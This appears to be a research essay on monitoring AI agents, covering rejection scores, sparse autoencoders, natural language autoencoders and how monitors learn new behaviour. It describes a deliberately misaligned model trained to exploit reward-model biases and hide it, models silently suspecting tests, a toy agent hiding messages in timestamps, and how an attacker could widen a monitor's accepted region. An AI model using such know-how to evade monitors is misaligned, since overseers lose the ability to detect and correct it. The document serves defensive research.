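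A direct test on language models looks feasible. Feng and colleagues have released MOOD's data, and public SAEs exist for the Gemma 2 models they used. Researchers could measure how often reconstruction error, feature counts or unseen features flag the seven failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, and whether the feature labels describe those failures correctly. The public SAEs were trained on general text that probably includes flattery and insecure code, so to make a failure unfamiliar, researchers would also have to train new SAEs on text that excludes it.

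## What a monitor can do after it rejects an input

A rejected input may still be harmless, so a rejection alone can justify a response that causes little disruption, but interrupting someone's work requires stronger evidence.

The simplest response is to report the score beside the feature strengths. For the timestamp agent's activation in the toy catalogue, the monitor would report both "formatting a date" at strength 3 and the 55% of the activation that the features leave out. This needs no threshold, although a p-value would help a reader judge whether 55% is unusual. The monitor should also save rejected activations so people can study them later. At two bytes per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. Saving every activation from a million tokens takes about 8 gigabytes, while the most unusual 1% take about 80 megabytes.

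The monitor can also send the case to a slower monitor or a person, which takes more resources. The score then needs a known false-alarm rate, set so that the number of flagged cases matches how many the slower monitor or person can review. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10 million conversations were harmful, people had to read about 2,200 flagged conversations for each real case. Adding a second monitor that passes on 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms reduces that number to 57.

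That saving depends on the second monitor detecting what the first could not identify. The guard model that caught 0.6% of lies about function calls would discard nearly all such lies here too. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as the agent's scripts and files, and a reviewer should know which tokens caused the rejection.

A company could also let the agent continue with fewer permissions, for example by blocking network transfers until somebody has reviewed the case. The score must then be ready before the agent acts. A threshold on the highest score in a conversation works because the monitor can respond as soon as one token exceeds it, but perplexity averaged over a whole conversation is available only after the conversation ends. Since a high score doesn't identify what the agent is doing, the limits should cover the actions that are hardest to undo. If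 1% of 10 million harmless conversations trigger the limits and 5% of those need a blocked action, the limits disrupt 5,000 conversations.

Stopping the system is the most disruptive response, and novelty alone will rarely justify it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor would stop 1,000 harmless conversations out of 10 million. If the same threshold caught 10 of the 100 harmful ones, 99% of the stops would be mistakes. A stop can also do damage, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a database. It makes more sense to require evidence of harm in addition to novelty, such as a "security bypass" alarm or a reviewer's finding.

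### Describing an activation in free text

A slower monitor could describe the rejected activation in free text instead of matching it to a list of known features. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 does this with two language models, both initialized as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and it writes four or five short snippets of text. The activation reconstructor receives only that text. It keeps the model's layers up to layer $\ell$, where the original activation came from, and a learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

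Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer $AV$ writes, and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to a small error more likely. Nothing in this loss rewards true or even readable text. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

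The best evidence that free text can go beyond a catalogue comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included invented documents about 52 biases that reward models (the models that score answers during training) supposedly share. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. AI agents then had to discover why the model behaved oddly.

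Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had the invented documents in its training text, but the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held the knowledge. However, NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

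In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They used an NLA to describe 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. In a blackmail evaluation, though, the NLA descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's visible text, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the short passage expressing it.

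Describing every token would avoid such misses, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor could use a rejection score to select which tokens to describe.

### False statements in the descriptions

The verbalizer often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about other details.

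Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test is too noisy to check individual claims. Both findings concern claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the text, unlike claims about what the model is thinking.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the description is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it shows only that the text has enough information to identify the activation. A shelf number can also be used to identify a book, but it doesn't describe the book's contents.

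The experiments in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* support this argument. The researchers trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from normal summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. The NLA that started from false summaries explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the other's 70%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

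False text may have worked so well because it usually still quoted the last token correctly. An NLA that started from only the part of each summary about the last token reached 67%. These results come from a small model and little training data. Anthropic's larger NLA makes plausible claims far more often but explains only 61% of the variance, so better reconstruction didn't go with better accuracy here either.

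Paraphrasing the verbalizer's text or translating it into French hardly harmed the reconstruction, so the verbalizer doesn't seem to be hiding information in a private code. A false claim can still be informative if it is false in a consistent way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests single claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets, and it describes cases where the reconstruction depends on a false claim. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses invented details differently. It reconstructs the source text from the activation and then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so a person can inspect the reconstructed text. In a case study on unfamiliar data, this produced fewer invented details.

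### Would an NLA reveal something new?

If a description cannot capture something new, the reconstruction should be worse than usual. Reconstruction error seems to be untested as a novelty score, and there are two reasons to expect a weak signal. First, the increase in error may be small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose an NLA normally misses 30% of an activation's squared length, and something new makes up 10% of one activation's squared length and is lost completely. The error on that activation is then 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37%, which would not stand out if ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Second, the verbalizer samples its text at random, so the error would vary between descriptions of the same activation, and the monitor would have to average several to reduce that variation.

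Results on fine-tuned models are discouraging for the same idea. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of the models the NLAs were trained on. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model, so a model can acquire new behaviour with little effect on reconstruction error.

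The descriptions themselves may be more useful. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested unchanged verbalizers on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers can't have copied it from nearby text, where it never appears, but they might have guessed it from the hints. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. A monitor could similarly subtract the average activation of a routine file edit from a rejected activation and describe the difference.

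A verbalizer that writes free text isn't limited to a finite catalogue, so it can write "hiding a message in file timestamps" even if no feature has that label. But it still produces snippets for every input, and its training never rewards it for writing "I don't recognise this". Its mistakes may also be more convincing than a catalogue's, since a fluent sentence about backing up files sounds more like an explanation than "formatting a date: 3". A reviewer should treat the text as a hypothesis and check it against the agent's files and actions.

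### From unknown to known

Describing one rejected input doesn't help the monitor recognise the next one of the same kind. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) formally defined the wider task. An open-world system has a recogniser that can return "unknown", a process for labelling the unknown inputs, and a way to add the new classes without retraining everything. Bendale and Boult assumed that people would do the labelling. Their image classifier represents each class by an average, so adding a class mostly means computing one more average. Adding a difference-in-means probe to a monitor is about as simple.

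*Multi-stage Deep Classifier Cascades for Open World Recognition* (Guo, Purohit and colleagues, 2019) adds a separate classifier for each new class and leaves the old ones unchanged. An input passes from one classifier to the next until one accepts it. If none does, the system holds the input in a buffer until there are enough similar cases to train another classifier. The system needs outside information about which cases belong together, such as a hashtag shared by several tweets. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be use of the same tool.

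Active monitoring asks a person for labels while the system is running. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, applied it to image classifiers. Their monitor divides each class's activations into clusters and measures how far a new activation $p$ is from a cluster with centre $c$ and radius $r_i$ in dimension $i$:

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{\lvert c_i - p_i \rvert}{r_i}$$

If the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class exceeds a threshold, initially 1, the monitor asks a person for the right label. What happens next depends on the answer:

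- If the classifier was right, the warning was false. Once fewer than 90% of warnings are correct, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.
- If the classifier was wrong, the monitor keeps the image and its label. When it has enough examples of a new class, about 300 for handwritten digits, it retrains a copy of the classifier to include that class.

The system started with five digits and learned all ten using up to 3,000 questions. Of its warnings, 81% were correct, compared with 60% for a monitor based on boxes and 71% for one based on softmax. On traffic signs, the softmax monitor did better than the system, at 75% against 67%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier adapted during operation was right 54% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on all ten classes from the start.

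About half the incoming images initially belonged to new classes, which makes this test much easier than searching for rare harm. If a monitor raises 45 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, its precision is 0.04%. A rule that raises the threshold whenever precision is below 90% would keep raising it until the monitor warned about almost nothing. Lukina and colleagues also assume the person is always available and right.

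### Grouping the rejected cases

People can label faster if similar cases arrive together. In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) built a system that identifies which image generator made an artificial photograph of a face, rejects pictures from unknown generators, and sorts the rejected ones into groups. The dataset has 1,000 pictures from each of ten known and ten unknown generators.

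The rejection score uses all the logits $l_k$:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{l_k(x)}$$

Logits of $(5, 3, 1)$ give a score of −5.1 and logits of $(1, -1, -3)$ give −1.1, so the weaker match gets the higher score. The threshold accepts 95% of known validation pictures and is set without using any unknown pictures.

The system compares each rejected picture with the groups it has already found. A picture that fits none of them goes into a buffer. When the buffer holds 700 pictures, the system runs a clustering algorithm to find dense groups and adopts any compact group of at least 300 as a new generator. It drops pictures that remain ungrouped after four attempts.

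In the main test, the system began with groups for seven of the unknown generators and had to discover the other three. It found all three, and its final groups were 99.2% pure, meaning nearly every picture in a group came from the same generator. Known pictures it had rejected by mistake mostly stayed ungrouped, which kept them from forming false discoveries. With other choices of generators, it sometimes missed one.

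The rejection step was the weak point. It caught only 48% of unknown pictures, despite an AUROC of 0.886, so more than half never reached the grouping stage. In a test that skipped rejection, editing the pictures also lowered the purity of the groups, from 89% for originals to 47% after one edit, such as cropping or compression, and 29% after three.

The choice of representation mattered even more. Activations from a classifier trained to tell the known generators apart grouped the unknown ones no better than chance. Descriptors of fine image texture worked much better, and combining the two worked best. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier discards whatever it doesn't need to separate its known classes. A monitor should therefore group full activations or residuals rather than lists of catalogue features.

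A minimum group size of 300 would also prevent reviewers from discovering the timestamp trick in the earlier example, because the score flagged only 45 cases of it. Those cases would be mixed in with 100,000 false alarms, and the first groups to form would probably be harmless inputs, such as code in rare programming languages. A lower minimum would let reviewers find rarer behaviour, but they would have to read many more groups that formed by chance.

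### Using SAEs to discover unknown concepts

Once a group exists, someone has to work out what its members have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to this than to detecting concepts people have already specified. They note that the best-known negative results all start from a known concept. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers on SAE features did not beat classifiers on the original activations. They suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation. The positive results they cite start without a concept, for example when researchers want to find out what predicts clicks on a headline. An SAE can then supply candidate concepts, which a probe cannot.

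This suggests that a monitor should use probes to raise alarms about known harms and an SAE to investigate rejected cases. For example, if feature 31,407 fires in 40 of 45 grouped conversations but in only one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a reviewer should read the passages that activate it.

Peng and colleagues, however, use "unknown" to mean that the researcher cannot name the concept in advance, though the SAE may have learned it already. Their argument therefore covers unlabelled features and new combinations but not directions that the SAE lacks. The audit of the misaligned Haiku model counts against a stronger version of the argument, since that was a discovery task and the SAE still didn't help. Earlier agents had succeeded at the task with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, including invented documents. An SAE can apparently help its users discover things they don't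 know, provided its training text contained them. Peng and colleagues accept that results on known concepts have been improving.

### Adding the missing feature

If the catalogue lacks the direction, someone has to add it. Koriagin and colleagues do this by training a second SAE on the residuals of the first. The second SAE's decoder has no constant term, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction unless one of its features fires. The first SAE stays frozen, so rules based on its features keep working.

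Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, leave room for unnamed features from the start. Working with images, they train one part of the catalogue on named concepts, freeze it, and then train 36 free features on whatever it leaves out:

$$\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{named}} + \hat{h}_{\text{free}} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_{\text{free}} \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{h}_{\text{named}}$ and $\hat{h}_{\text{free}}$ are the two parts' reconstructions, and $z_{\text{free}}$ holds the strengths of the free features. The free features get no labels in training, so the researchers found meaningful ones by looking through the images that activated each feature most.

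Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, add features where the residual keeps pointing the same way. Their method links specific features to broader ones and collects the residuals from activations where a linked set fires together. If those residuals share a stable direction, a step called residual completion reuses a matching feature or, if there is none, trains a new one. This could suit a monitor because it ignores one-off errors, but for the same reason it would miss a behaviour that occurred only once.

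Learning from the residual lets the monitor detect the new behaviour but doesn't remove the false reading of date formatting. In the toy catalogue, the timestamp agent's true direction is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, but a second SAE would learn only the part outside the catalogue, $(0, 0, 1)$. The activation $(2, 3, 4)$ then reads as "editing a file" at 2, "formatting a date" at 3 and "hiding messages in timestamps" at 4. Removing the false reading requires either retraining the features together or subtracting 0.75 times the new feature's strength from "formatting a date". The subtraction would be wrong whenever the agent really did format a date.

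Any of these additions changes the residual and the number of active features, so the developer also has to recalibrate the thresholds that depend on them.

### How an update can hide later cases

Marking a case as harmless teaches the monitor to accept other inputs near it. Suppose the system of Lukina and colleagues gives a false warning for an input at distance 3. If the system has twice as many examples of that class as it needs, its formula raises the threshold from 1 to 2. That doubles the width of the accepted region in every dimension, so with ten dimensions the volume grows by a factor of 1,024, and nobody has examined the added space. The 20 Swahili examples that cut false alarms in MOOD carry a similar risk, because no harmful Swahili was available to test whether the monitor would accept that too. An attacker could exploit this by sending odd but harmless inputs until the monitor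 accepts the region that contains the planned attack.

Adding a feature with the wrong label can be worse than not adding one. If a reviewer mistakes the timestamp trick for routine log maintenance and adds a feature with that name, later cases of the trick will have a small residual and a label that makes them look harmless. The monitor would have rejected some of these cases before the update.

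At least one such mistake becomes likely as cases accumulate. If a reviewer wrongly clears 10% of harmful cases, the chance of clearing at least one of 45 is 99%, and one may be enough to hide the rest. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree lowers the chance to 36%, though real reviewers will often be fooled by the same cases. A developer can limit the damage by keeping every cleared case with the reason for clearing it, and by running the old monitor on a sample of new conversations. If the old version rejects many cases that the new one labels "log maintenance", somebody should reread those cases.
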